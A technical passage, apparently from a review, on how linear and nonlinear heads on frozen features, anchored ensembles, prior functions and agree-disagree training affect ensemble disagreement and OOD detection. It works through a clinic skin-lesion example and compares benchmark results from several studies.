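If the classes overlap so much that no direction separates them even partly, the loss has a finite minimum. The heads then converge to the same weights in every direction the data cover, with or without a penalty.

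In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam reached zero training error but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction. They also cite later work showing that for adaptive methods such as AdaGrad, the final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size. Gillis and Spadon train their linear heads with Adam for 40 epochs, so their results needn't match what gradient descent would give in the limit.

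### Stopping early works like a hidden anchor

Most people train a head for far fewer than 110,000 steps, so it keeps some of its starting noise even in directions that the data cover. If the average loss per example is treated as quadratic, with curvature h in a given direction, each step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining noise in that direction by 1 − ηh. After t steps, a fraction of about exp(−ηht) is left. A head anchored at its starting weights with a penalty of strength 1/(ηt) would keep a fraction 1/(1 + ηht).

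When ηht is 0.1, both fractions are about 0.91. At 1 they are 0.37 for early stopping and 0.50 for anchoring, and at 10 they are 0.00005 and 0.09. Early stopping therefore ranks directions in the same order as anchoring, but it removes more of the noise in directions with plenty of data.

Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for any smooth convex loss. They compare t steps of gradient descent from zero with the minimum under a penalty of strength 1/(ηt). The two weight vectors are at most 45 degrees apart, and their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. The theorem also covers heads with random starts if one measures the weights from the starting point. The penalty then pulls towards that point, as an anchor does. The guarantee is loose, since two vectors 45 degrees apart can make quite different predictions, but it can't be much tighter in general. Wu and colleagues give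 a two-example dataset on which the distance between the two solutions grows without limit, though extremely slowly.

Early stopping thus gives plain heads a prior that nobody chose. After t steps at learning rate η on n examples, the equivalent prior variance is ηt/n. If the clinic draws starting weights with variance 0.01 and uses a learning rate of 0.01, this prior variance matches the variance of the starting weights after 900 steps. Training for 9,000 steps on the same photos would reduce disagreement along the directions the photos cover, with no more evidence to justify the reduction.

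Calibration is an independent reason to stop early. Wu and colleagues study noisy labels that follow a true logistic model, with at least as many feature dimensions as examples. They prove that gradient descent with the right stopping time gives probabilities that approach the true ones as data accumulate. If gradient descent runs to convergence, the model's calibration error stays above a positive constant and its expected loss on new data is infinite. However, the right stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice. The result also concerns one model's probabilities, so a stopping time that is good for calibration need not give the right amount of disagreement between ensemble members.

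### Anchored classifier heads

Anchors make the prior explicit. Pearce and colleagues give the anchored loss for classifiers, which is cross-entropy plus the usual penalty for moving away from the anchor. Write ℓ(w) for the cross-entropy and Λ for the prior precision, the inverse of the prior covariance (Λ = I/λ if all weights have variance λ). A head with anchor w₀ minimises

ℓ(w) + ½(w − w₀)ᵀΛ(w − w₀).

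At the minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇ℓ(w) + Λ(w − w₀) = 0. Let w* be the solution when the anchor is zero, which means that ∇ℓ(w*) + Λw* = 0. For a head that ends up near w*, a first-order expansion gives

∇ℓ(w) ≈ ∇ℓ(w*) + H(w − w*),

where H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ is the curvature matrix of the loss at w* (not the entropy, for which H stood earlier). Substituting this and subtracting the equation for w* leaves (H + Λ)(w − w*) ≈ Λw₀. With Σ = (H + Λ)⁻¹, the solution is w ≈ w* + ΣΛw₀. The anchors have covariance Λ⁻¹, so the trained weights have covariance

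ΣΛ · Λ⁻¹ · ΛΣ = ΣΛΣ.

The matrix Σ is the covariance in the Laplace approximation, which replaces the exact posterior with a normal distribution with the same peak and the same curvature there. Anchored classifiers therefore give the Laplace variance in unseen directions but too little variance elsewhere, the same shortcoming that anchored regression heads have. A prior function that is linear in the features is again equivalent to an anchor, because the substitution w = w₀ + u works with any loss.

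The expansion is fairly accurate in the nine-photo example with λ = 1. It predicts that anchors of 1 and −1 shift the first weight by 0.44 and −0.44. The exact shifts are 0.48 and −0.41.

The new element is the factor p(1 − p) in H. An example that the classifier gets right with probability 0.99 contributes 25 times less curvature than one at 0.5. Confident examples therefore do little to pin down the weights, as these four training sets at (1, 0) show (all with λ = 1):

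| Labels at (1, 0) | p | Laplace variance of the logit | Anchored variance of the logit | Anchored spread of p (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 benign, 4 malignant | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.095 | 0.077 |
| 9 benign | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.063 |
| 450 benign, 450 malignant | 0.50 | 0.0044 | 0.00002 | 0.0011 |
| 900 benign | 0.994 | 0.16 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |

The variance of the logit falls quickly as data accumulate when the labels are evenly split, but slowly when they are unanimous. With unanimous labels, a hundred times as many photos reduce the Laplace variance only from 0.44 to 0.16, because 900 benign labels rule out a low logit but hardly distinguish a logit of 5 from one of 6. The heads' probabilities still agree closely because they are all near 1.

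To first order, the variance of a predicted probability is

[p(1 − p)]² · φ(x)ᵀΣΛΣφ(x).

The second factor contains the information about unfamiliar directions. The first factor depends only on how confident the ensemble is. For the same variance of the logit, it makes the variance of p about 640 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. An ensemble that is confident about the carpet will therefore disagree little about it, even if the carpet lies largely in unseen directions. The ensemble can disagree much more about an ordinary mole near the decision boundary.

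Jain and Bates's approximation gives the mutual information score as the variance of p divided by 2p(1 − p), so the score falls only 25-fold between the same two probabilities. Someone who cares mainly about novelty could also measure the variance of the logits, which avoids the p(1 − p) factor. However, logits vary more for inputs whose feature vectors have larger norms, as regression outputs do.

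Adding noise to the targets can supply the missing variance here too. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss is still defined when a noisy label falls outside [0, 1]. Adding normal noise with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to each label contributes ΣHΣ to the covariance, which brings the total to Σ(H + Λ)Σ = Σ. Finding the pᵢ requires one preliminary fit.

Randomly reweighting the examples, as a bootstrap does, is less reliable. Weights with mean 1 and variance 1 replace each pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the noise term with the squared error of that prediction. If the probabilities are right, the two are equal on average, but a classifier that fits its training labels confidently has tiny squared errors, so reweighting adds too little noise. With nine benign labels, it adds only about a fifth of the noise needed.

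### Nonlinear heads and priors that use more than the features

Once a head has a hidden layer, its training problem is no longer convex, so a shared penalty no longer forces the heads into one solution. Different starting weights can, but need not, lead to different functions, and Gillis and Spadon found that an extra layer did not prevent collapse by itself. Anchors and prior functions also stop being equivalent, because adding the outputs of two nonlinear networks is different from adding their weights. A penalty on the weights therefore no longer amounts to a prior on the output.

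No head or prior function that receives only φ(x) can undo feature collapse, however flexible it is. A prior function that takes the photo itself as input can get around this, because a random function of the pixels can give a carpet and a mole different values even if their features are the same.

Osband and colleagues expect members with prior functions to agree on observed data "with sufficient network capacity and optimization". But a head that sees only φ(x) may be unable to cancel its prior function on those data, however large it is. Suppose two mole photos have the same features and the same label, and one member's prior function gives them 0.6 and −0.4. The trainable part must add the same correction to both, so the best fit under squared error leaves errors of 0.5 and −0.5. Other members have different prior functions and make different errors, so they disagree about photos they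 trained on.

More data don't help. Say m training moles share the same features, the prior function has variance s² on each photo, and its values on any two moles have correlation c. The trainable part can subtract only the average of the prior function over the m moles. On a new mole with those features, the variance across members is

s²(1 − c)(1 + 1/m),

which never falls below s²(1 − c). On a carpet with the same features, if its prior values are uncorrelated with those of the moles, the variance approaches s²(1 + c) as m grows.

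If c = 0, the ensemble disagrees equally about moles and carpet, and the prior function has only added noise. If c = 0.95, the ensemble disagrees 39 times as much about the carpet as about moles. Such a prior function is useful only to the extent that it already gives similar values to familiar photos and different values to unfamiliar ones. A small random network on raw pixels might respond mostly to brightness and colour, so the ensemble could disagree more about a badly lit mole than about a mole-coloured carpet.

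The problem may not show up on the training set. With 900 linearly independent feature vectors, a linear head can fit any 900 numbers, including the exact negatives of its prior function's values. The members would then agree on every training photo but disagree about new moles, because the fitted corrections do not generalize. The clinic would have to measure disagreement on ordinary moles held out of training.

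One remedy is to give the trainable part the same inputs as the prior. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) does this in some experiments with the epinet, a small network attached to a larger one. An epinet takes the features and a random vector z. Each value of z gives a different prediction, so sampling z replaces training separate heads. The epinet's output is the sum of a trainable part and a fixed random prior network, and its gradients do not alter the features.

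In the tests on synthetic data, the prior consists of eight tiny networks that take the raw input x and whose outputs are weighted by the entries of z. The trainable part takes x as well as the base network's last-layer features, so it has the information needed to cancel the prior. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) describes the same arrangement for a large pretrained model, with a tunable scale on the prior. The prior network in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) also acts directly on x.

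This supplies the missing information, but the data are still limited. The ensemble members will agree about new moles only if their trainable parts learn a correction from raw pixels that holds beyond the training photos. The clinic chose a frozen backbone to avoid learning from pixels with only 900 photos.

### What the theory of very wide networks adds

Exact results for nonlinear networks exist mainly in the limit of infinite width. In the standard version of that limit, each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves like a linear model whose fixed features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity between two inputs in terms of these gradients. Because the gradients stay fixed, there is no feature learning, meaning that training does not change the network's internal representation.

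Zanger and colleagues work in this limit and assume fully connected networks, independent normal starting weights and continuous-time gradient descent on squared error. They prove the equivalence between random network distillation and ensemble variance, and also that output heads sharing all their hidden layers are statistically independent throughout training. As a result, half the average squared error of K distillation heads on one shared body has the same distribution as the variance of K + 1 separately trained networks.

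This result doesn't show that a few heads on a frozen backbone can replace an ensemble of whole networks. Zanger and colleagues attribute the independence to the absence of feature learning, and a frozen backbone doesn't learn features either. But their theorem applies in the infinite limit, where every random network has the same kernel, so using separate networks has no advantage. Real networks of finite width can learn different features, while a pretrained backbone supplies only one set. Heads on that backbone can be independent draws and still all make the same mistake, such as confusing a carpet with a mole.

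The paper's experiments support the theory within its scope. With two-layer networks trained on ten points in three dimensions, the gap between distillation error and ensemble variance shrank steadily as the networks got wider. The paper leaves open what happens at finite width, where features change during training.

Frozen features simplify the theory in one respect. The variance of a wide whole-network ensemble depends on two kernels, one for the random initial functions and one for how training changes them. Because these kernels differ, the variance is generally not that of a Bayesian posterior, and Zanger and colleagues have to construct a special random target to correct it. For linear heads on a frozen backbone, both kernels are proportional to φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), so the only correction needed is the target noise that noisy labels require.

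Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, study wide but finite networks, where the kernel varies between ensemble members. They separate two sources of disagreement. Functional noise is the random function that each network computes before training. Kernel noise is the randomness in the gradients, which makes networks generalise differently from the same labels. In their approximation, the kernel-noise terms shrink in proportion to 1/width, so only functional noise remains at infinite width. The analysis assumes squared error and nearly linear training. The formal results mostly cover networks with one hidden layer, and the extension to ordinary nonlinear training relies on a conjecture about how little the kernel changes.

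Linear heads on a shared backbone have no kernel noise at any width, because they all use the same features. Kobayashi and colleagues tested something similar in whole networks by giving every member the same starting weights and adding a different untrained random network to each output, which is effectively a randomized prior function. They also tested the reverse, removing functional noise by subtracting each network's initial output.

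For ensembles of five networks trained on handwritten digits, the AUROC for detecting photos of clothing was 0.974 with both functional and kernel noise, 0.988 with functional noise alone and 0.924 with kernel noise alone. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers poorly with both sources (0.557) and with kernel noise alone (0.554), and did worse than guessing with functional noise alone (0.455). Larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy scored between 0.894 and 0.900 in all three versions. Removing kernel noise therefore does not always hurt detection, but these networks trained all their layers, which is not possible with a frozen backbone.

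Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, are more sceptical about what ensemble variance means. Each model in their ensembles has its own set of D random features, where D exceeds the number of training examples N. They train only the output weights, starting from zero and using squared error with little or no penalty. Under mild conditions on the features, they prove that the average of infinitely many unpenalised models equals a single model with infinitely many features. The variance at an input is therefore the expected squared difference between one finite model and the infinite one. It measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity rather than with more data.

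The two can coincide. If the random features follow a normal distribution, Dern and colleagues show that the variance is the Bayesian posterior variance multiplied by

‖h∞‖²/(D − N − 1),

where ‖h∞‖² measures the complexity of the infinite model's fit. The variance then ranks inputs correctly, but its size still depends on capacity. With 900 examples, going from 2,048 to 4,096 features would cut it by a factor of 2.8 without a single new label. For more realistic features even the ranking can be wrong. In an experiment with six data points and 200 features of the kind found in ordinary networks, the ensemble variance differed substantially from the Bayesian variance across the input range.

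This criticism doesn't transfer directly to heads on a frozen backbone. The members of Dern's ensembles differ only in their features, and a shared backbone removes that difference. Given the same features, they would all reach the same solution, because they all start at zero. The clinic's linear heads share identical features and differ only in their starting weights, anchors or target noise. Because the heads' features are fixed, their disagreement can't measure the effect of drawing more features.

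Nonlinear heads bring some of that variation back. Each head has its own random hidden layer on top of φ(x), so part of the disagreement may reflect the width of those layers. The clinic could check by training a second set of heads on the same 900 photos, with hidden layers four times as wide and the size of the prior unchanged. Any disagreement that disappears was due to limited width rather than a lack of data.

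## Benchmark measurements of collapse and of OOD detection

In theory, plain heads should end up nearly alike when training examples far outnumber features. The most detailed measurements come from a July 2026 study by Gillis and Spadon. They froze a series of networks, trained 32 linear heads on the features of each, and used the heads' disagreement to detect OOD inputs. They ran each comparison with ten random seeds and called a difference significant only if a paired test across the seeds gave p < 0.05.

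Their central experiment uses a ResNet-18 that classifies 94.0% of CIFAR-10 test photos correctly. The near-OOD inputs are other small everyday photos from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The far-OOD inputs are images of house numbers, textures and handwritten digits. The heads train with cross-entropy for 40 epochs, or about 3,900 steps.

Heads are more likely to agree in this setup than in the clinic's. The network outputs 512 features and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photos, so the training photos may cover every feature direction. The backbone was also trained on the same photos and labels, so its features separate the classes before any head starts training. The clinic has fewer photos than features, and its backbone was not trained on lesion labels, so its plain heads would probably keep more of their initial differences.

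### Different weights, same predictions

One way to measure collapse is to compare the heads' weights. Weight diversity is 1 minus the average absolute cosine between two heads' weight vectors, so it is 0 if all the vectors are parallel and 1 if they are all at right angles. On CIFARNet, a small convolutional network with 256 features and five classes, independent random starting weights would score about 0.98. After training, plain heads scored 0.037 on CIFARNet and 0.273 on ResNet-18.

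But heads with very different weights can make the same predictions, because a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores. Suppose there are one feature and two classes, and one head has weights 2 and 0 while another has weights 0 and −2. The weight vectors are at right angles, so their weight diversity is 1. Yet in both heads, the first class's score minus the second's is twice the feature's value, so the heads give the same probabilities for every input.

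Gillis and Spadon therefore also measure function diversity. One measure is the variance of the heads' predicted probabilities. Another is 1 minus the linear CKA of their activations, where linear CKA is a similarity between 0 and 1 that ignores rotations and overall scale. For plain two-layer heads on frozen features of handwritten digits, the CKA-based measure was only 0.015.

Adding more plain heads didn't improve detection. With one-layer heads on the same digits, the AUROC for near-OOD inputs was 0.924 with 4 heads and 0.923 with 128. Four heads give a very noisy estimate of variance, but that noise evidently didn't limit detection.

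An earlier paper with some of the same authors, *Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery* (Gillis, Xu and colleagues, 2025), was more optimistic about random starting weights. Gillis, Xu and colleagues trained 100 linear heads together with their backbone and concluded that random initialization was enough to obtain epistemic uncertainty. Their evidence for diversity was that the heads' weights varied, but heads with different weights can still make similar predictions. They also identified uncertain photos by low confidence, so their results provide little evidence about disagreement.

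### Shared gradients are not the cause

A frozen backbone receives no gradients, so collapse there can't come from gradients that heads share through the backbone, which is the cause Gillis and Spadon give. The loss for plain heads is a sum with one term per head, so no head affects another during training. Training a head alone on the same batches would give it the same weights as training it with the others.

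Their results on handwritten digits are consistent with this. They trained two-layer heads once on a frozen backbone and once together with the backbone. Function diversity was 0.015 with the frozen backbone and 0.024 with the trainable one, so the heads collapsed at least as much without shared gradients. But prediction variance fell further with joint training, from 0.124 to 0.023 (×10⁻³). Shared gradients may have contributed, or the trainable backbone may have made every head more confident.

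Anumasa and colleagues attribute the convergence to the heads sharing their features, labels and objective. This explanation fits better because it also covers these two-layer heads, which converged even though their loss isn't convex.

For the collapse, Gillis and Spadon cite Kirsch (2024), *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, which describes a different mechanism. Kirsch divided 24 separately trained networks, which also shared no gradients, into groups and measured the disagreement between the groups' averaged predictions. As the groups grew, the averages converged and the disagreement vanished, as it must when each average contains more independent members.

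### Plain heads against simpler detectors

On ResNet-18, disagreement among 32 plain heads detected unfamiliar photos less well than the original network's confidence did. The table gives the AUROC for each method. All the ensembles use the mutual information score.

| Detector on the same frozen ResNet-18 | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, one network | 0.859 | 0.909 |
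| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.887 | 0.934 |
| Plain heads | 0.812 | 0.858 |
| Heads with orthogonal weights | 0.843 | 0.892 |
| Two-layer heads, no penalty | 0.725 | 0.758 |
| Two-layer heads, covariance penalty | 0.858 | 0.912 |
| Label-free directions | 0.807 | 0.906 |

Maximum softmax probability is the probability the network gives its top class, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar photo. Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance in feature space from a new photo to its 50th nearest training photo. It uses the same features as the heads, so feature collapse can't explain why plain heads score lower than it does, by 0.075 on near-OOD photos and 0.076 on far-OOD photos. The features contain information about novelty that the heads' disagreement doesn't capture.

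AUROC somewhat overstates how well the plain heads perform. At a threshold that catches 95% of the positives, their false-positive rate is 90.0% for both near and far inputs, compared with 53.1% and 28.2% for maximum softmax probability. With a second disagreement score, the average divergence between pairs of heads, the rate is 100%. This is probably because the heads agree almost perfectly on many photos of both kinds, so the scores bunch near zero and no threshold can separate them.

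All seeds in this comparison use the same trained ResNet-18 and vary only the heads, so the reported standard deviations, mostly below 0.01, exclude variation between backbones. The comparison with maximum softmax probability also isn't perfectly matched, because that score comes from the network's original output layer, while the heads were trained from scratch.

The last row of the table comes from a method that uses no labels. It finds 32 orthogonal directions along which the training features are as close to zero as possible, then scores a new photo by the fraction of its feature vector's length that lies in those directions. This score roughly matches plain heads on near-OOD photos and beats them on far-OOD photos. That result fits the theory for squared error, where disagreement also depends on poorly covered directions and not on labels.

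Dividing the score by the length of the feature vector raised the near-OOD AUROC by at least 0.16 on each of four backbones. Without the division, the AUROC on ResNet-18 falls to 0.680 on near-OOD data and 0.790 on far-OOD data. But the division can also remove a useful signal. On WRN-10-4, a wider and more accurate network than CIFARNet, it lowered the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.794 to 0.300.

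Plain heads look better on data with many ambiguous inputs. In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) trained ten linear heads on a frozen ResNet-18 for DirtyMNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with artificial ones that could belong to several classes. For separating ordinary digits from out-of-distribution images, the heads' mutual information had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.977 for the single network's entropy. Some of this gain may come from retraining the output layer, which also raised accuracy from 80.0% to 83.5%.

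The difference was much larger in separating foreign images from ambiguous digits, where mutual information scored 0.962 and entropy scored 0.761. Mutual information is meant to make this distinction, but CIFAR-10 hardly tests it because it has few ambiguous photos.

### Two penalties that restore diversity

The first remedy that Gillis and Spadon test pushes the heads' weight vectors towards right angles. It adds to the loss three times the average squared cosine between the weight vectors of each pair of heads. On ResNet-18, this raised weight diversity from 0.273 to 0.991, and AUROC from 0.812 to 0.843 on near-OOD data and from 0.858 to 0.892 on far-OOD data. The penalty therefore had some effect on predictions, even though the heads could in principle satisfy it without changing their predictions.

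With two-layer heads on handwritten digits, the same penalty on the first layer had almost no effect because the second layer could undo it, and function diversity stayed at 0.015. Steger and colleagues tried a different weight penalty, which grows as two heads' weights get closer together. The results were identical to those of plain heads at the reported precision.

The second remedy acts on what the heads compute. Each head gets an extra layer that turns φ(x) into D activations before the class scores. Let Z be the matrix of these activations, with one row for each of N training photos and one column for each activation of each of the K heads, centred so that every column averages zero. The penalty is

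Ω = (1/(KD)) · ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²,

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The matrix ZᵀZ/N contains the variances and covariances of the activations. Matching it to the identity matrix means giving every activation a variance of 1 and making every pair uncorrelated, whether the two belong to different heads or to the same one.

With a penalty weight of 0.5, AUROC on ResNet-18 reached 0.858 on near-OOD data and 0.912 on far-OOD data. The extra layer doesn't explain these scores, because two-layer heads without the penalty scored only 0.725 and 0.758, well below plain one-layer heads. However, comparing two-layer heads with and without the penalty can exaggerate its benefit. On handwritten digits, the penalty raised their near-OOD AUROC from 0.888 to 0.944, but plain one-layer heads already scored 0.925, so about two thirds of the gain only offset the drop caused by the extra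 layer.

Even at their best, the 32 heads were about as good at OOD detection as one network's maximum softmax probability. But their predictions were very well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.008 on familiar photos, compared with 0.044 for heads with orthogonal weights. On a larger network, WRN-28-10, the covariance penalty raised far-OOD AUROC from 0.922 to 0.946 compared with orthogonal heads, but it hardly changed near-OOD AUROC (0.878 to 0.881) and slightly increased calibration error (0.029 to 0.034).

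As the penalty's weight increased beyond about 0.5, function diversity kept rising but detection got worse. At a weight of 4, AUROC on ResNet-18 fell to 0.765 for near-OOD data and 0.833 for far-OOD data, and calibration error rose to 0.206. Gillis and Spadon found the best weight using OOD results, first on handwritten digits and then on CIFAR-10, and got 0.5 both times. Someone without examples of unfamiliar inputs would have to use their value and hope that it transfers.

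### More disagreement, worse detection

The covariance penalty made OOD detection worse on CIFARNet. Gillis and Spadon trained this network on five CIFAR-10 classes, where it was 81.0% accurate, and compared how well ten heads and ten separately trained networks detected the other five classes (near OOD) and house numbers (far OOD). They ran a similar comparison on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as the familiar classes.

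| | Prediction variance on familiar inputs (×10⁻³) | AUROC near | AUROC far | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFARNet: one network's confidence | – | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| CIFARNet: orthogonal heads | 0.054 | 0.644 | 0.679 | 0.135 |
| CIFARNet: covariance penalty | 9.27 | 0.591 | 0.605 | 0.090 |
| CIFARNet: ten whole networks | 22.14 | 0.666 | 0.672 | 0.035 |
| Digits: orthogonal heads | 0.008 | 0.931 | 0.992 | 0.001 |
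| Digits: covariance penalty | 0.900 | 0.931 | 0.978 | 0.009 |
| Digits: ten whole networks | 0.441 | 0.937 | 0.992 | 0.004 |

On CIFARNet, the covariance penalty produced about 170 times as much variance as orthogonal heads. A head's typical deviation from the ensemble's average rose from 0.7 to nearly 10 percentage points. Yet AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.591 on near-OOD data and from 0.679 to 0.605 on far-OOD data. In a separate CIFARNet experiment with 32 heads, the covariance penalty also had a lower AUROC than orthogonal weights (0.577 against 0.637 near and 0.544 against 0.676 far).

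The table reports variance on familiar photos, so an increase is not obviously an improvement, because heads that disagree equally about every input cannot distinguish familiar inputs from OOD ones. High variance is not harmful in itself either, since the ten whole networks had more than twice as much and the best near-OOD AUROC. On the handwritten digits, the penalised heads had twice the variance of the whole networks but were no better at detection. Two ensembles can have the same amount of disagreement but disagree about quite different inputs.

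A likely reason for the drop is that the covariance penalty is applied to the training photos, where the labels train all the heads toward the same predictions. If the features contain little beyond what the classes require, the heads can become uncorrelated only by picking up irrelevant variation, which is as common in familiar photos as in unfamiliar ones. Steger and colleagues saw a milder drop on DirtyMNIST. When they forced heads to make different predictions on the training data, the AUROC for separating foreign images from ambiguous digits was 0.954, versus 0.962 for plain heads, although each result was within the other's spread across runs.

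Calibration on CIFARNet improved while detection got worse. The network was overconfident, and averaging heads that disagree makes the predicted probabilities less extreme, which brought confidence closer to accuracy. Averaging has this effect whether or not the heads disagree more on novel photos, so better calibration is not evidence that disagreement indicates novelty.

By contrast, Kirsch found that in small networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information shrank on both familiar and unfamiliar images as the networks got wider, while the AUROC for detecting photos of clothing improved slightly.

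### Does feature quality decide?

Gillis and Spadon conclude that added diversity improves detection only when the features are good. When they replaced the CIFARNet backbone with WRN-10-4, which is 93.5% accurate on the same five classes, AUROC for plain heads rose from 0.646 to 0.746 on near-OOD data and from 0.697 to 0.845 on far-OOD data. Neither penalty raised AUROC as much on ResNet-18.

It is less clear whether good features also make the covariance penalty more useful. Another of their experiments compares four copies of WRN-28-10 that differ only in training. One had standard training and reached 95.0% accuracy. The other three were trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs, which lowered their accuracy to between 87.4% and 89.7%. Heads on the standard network were the best at detecting house numbers, but the covariance penalty helped least on that network. It beat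 orthogonal weights by 0.024 there, compared with 0.036, 0.044 and 0.057 on the other three, and the largest advantage was on the least accurate network.

In the test closest to the clinic's situation, the backbone is DistilBERT, a small language model that had not been trained on the task, and the heads sort newsgroup posts into five topics. Posts on five related topics are the near-OOD inputs, and documents with their words shuffled are the far-OOD inputs. Orthogonal weights helped again, raising weight diversity from 0.212 to 0.909 and far-OOD AUROC from 0.825 to 0.881. The covariance penalty did no better than orthogonal weights on shuffled documents and significantly worse on related topics, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.752.

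Gillis and Spadon attribute this to the quality of raw language-model features. But on a frozen CIFAR-100 classifier with only 74.0% accuracy, the covariance penalty raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.745 to 0.761. This doesn't refute their explanation, because accuracy on 100 classes isn't comparable with accuracy on five, but it shows that a user can't predict from accuracy alone whether the features are good enough. Without another measure of feature quality, the user would have to test the penalty on unfamiliar inputs.

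### Anchors and prior functions

None of these heads had anchors or prior functions. No published benchmark seems to compare heads that have them with plain heads at detecting OOD inputs from a pretrained classifier's frozen features, though three experiments come close.

Osband and colleagues attached their epinet to frozen ResNets trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The epinet's fixed prior combined a random network on the features with 30 small random networks on the image itself. They evaluated it by joint log-loss, which scores the probability given to several labels at once. Each test batch contained ten photos, made by repeating two.

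Joint log-loss rewards disagreement that doesn't affect ordinary log-loss. Suppose the same photo appears five times, and one head gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1. Averaged over the two heads, the probability of all five correct labels is (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵)/2, or about 0.30. A single model that gives the correct class 0.5 each time has the same average prediction for one photo, but its probability for all five labels is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The epinet clearly beat an ensemble of 100 whole networks on joint log-loss, but on ordinary log-loss it had no advantage over the single ResNet it was attached to.

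On ImageNet, performance dropped quickly when the prior was too large. On synthetic data, where the base network trained along with the epinet, joint predictions got worse when the prior was either too large or too small. This is evidence that prior functions can produce useful disagreement on frozen features. But the test photos all came from familiar classes. There were also no plain heads for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain on ImageNet came from the prior.

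*Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2023) tests an anchored model on top of a frozen ImageNet network. The model is small and predicts a layer's activations from the class probabilities, and the anchor penalizes it for moving away from its starting weights. The method averaged an AUROC of 0.842 across 14 datasets, compared with 0.824 for the previous best, and they report that it needs the anchor for its best results. However, its score is based on the size of the activations rather than on disagreement, and it often worked well with a single model, so the anchor's benefit there must come from something other than keeping ensemble members apart.

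*RewardUQ* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing anchored and plain heads. It trains 20 two-layer heads on fixed language-model features to predict which of two answers people prefer, and anchors each head to its own starting weights. A search over anchor strengths of 0 (plain heads), 0.1 and 1 selected 0 for two of the base models and a positive strength for most of the others. The selection score rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones, so it resembles the error test more than the novelty test. The same search also varied the learning rate and another penalty, and a setting could be selected because it scored only slightly higher than the rest. The results therefore suggest that anchors often helped a little or did no harm, but they don't show how much anchors changed the disagreement.

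## Experiments that train heads to disagree on chosen inputs

Anchors and prior functions make the heads start out different, and the training data determines where they still differ after training. A more direct approach is to train the heads to disagree on chosen inputs. In agree-disagree training, every head learns the correct labels for ordinary training examples, while a second loss term pushes the heads' predictions apart on other inputs, which need no labels. The clinic could train its heads to classify its 900 photos correctly and to disagree on blurred copies of them.

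### How the objective works

The version that Anumasa and colleagues use minimises

L = L_CE − λD.

L_CE is the heads' average cross-entropy on clean images. D measures their disagreement on the chosen inputs. For each input, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between a head's prediction and the ensemble's average prediction, averaged over the heads. This is the mutual information score, so training raises the score on the chosen inputs, and the user later reads that same score as a sign of unfamiliarity.

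D is zero when all heads agree. With five heads and natural logarithms, it can't exceed ln 5, or about 1.61, which it reaches when each head is certain of a different class. Anumasa and colleagues set λ to 0.3, so disagreement can lower the loss by at most 0.48. Confident mistakes on clean images can raise the loss without limit, so giving up much accuracy to increase disagreement wouldn't lower the loss overall.

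Suppose, for example, that there are three features, all the clean photos have φ = (1, 0, 0), and their blurred copies have φ = (1, 1, 0). Gradient descent then changes only the first two weights of each linear head. Fitting the labels keeps the heads' predictions close together at (1, 0, 0), so the heads separate mainly in their second weights. They will then disagree strongly at (0, 1, 0), but at (0, 0, 1) they will disagree exactly as much as plain heads would. If the backbone also mapped the blurred copies to (1, 0, 0), the heads would have to both agree and disagree on the same feature vector, which is impossible.

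### What the choice of inputs assumes

Choosing the inputs amounts to choosing a prior. Ordinary anchors make the prior equally wide in every direction of feature space, whereas training heads to disagree on chosen inputs lets the designer decide where the answer counts as unknown. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe their unlabelled data as specifying "the directions of functional variation that are most important to us".

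The assumption can be wrong. A blurred photo of a forest still shows a forest, and a network could learn to classify it from labelled examples, but the objective rewards disagreement about it anyway. The reward for disagreeing about blurred photos also doesn't depend on the amount of data, so it would be the same if the clinic had 9,000 clean photos instead of 900. The size of the disagreement on the chosen inputs therefore depends more on λ than on missing data, and it may not pass the data test.

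Lee and colleagues invented their method for a different purpose, to find several plausible rules when the training data don't determine which one is right. In their example, every training photo of a cow has a grass background and every camel stands on sand, so a classifier could use either the animal or the background. The method trains heads on a shared backbone to fit the labels while making their predictions statistically independent on unlabelled photos, then uses a few labels to pick the best head. It avoids rewarding disagreement directly because two heads that always give opposite answers can both be relying on the background, a problem the divergence D does not guard against.

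At about the same time, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained whole networks one after another. For two classes, each new network pays a penalty of

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

on the unlabelled inputs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for the first class. The penalty is zero when the networks confidently contradict each other and grows without limit when they confidently agree. They prove, for two binary cues that predict the label equally well, that if the first network uses one cue, the second will use the other. The proof requires unlabelled inputs in which the cues conflict.

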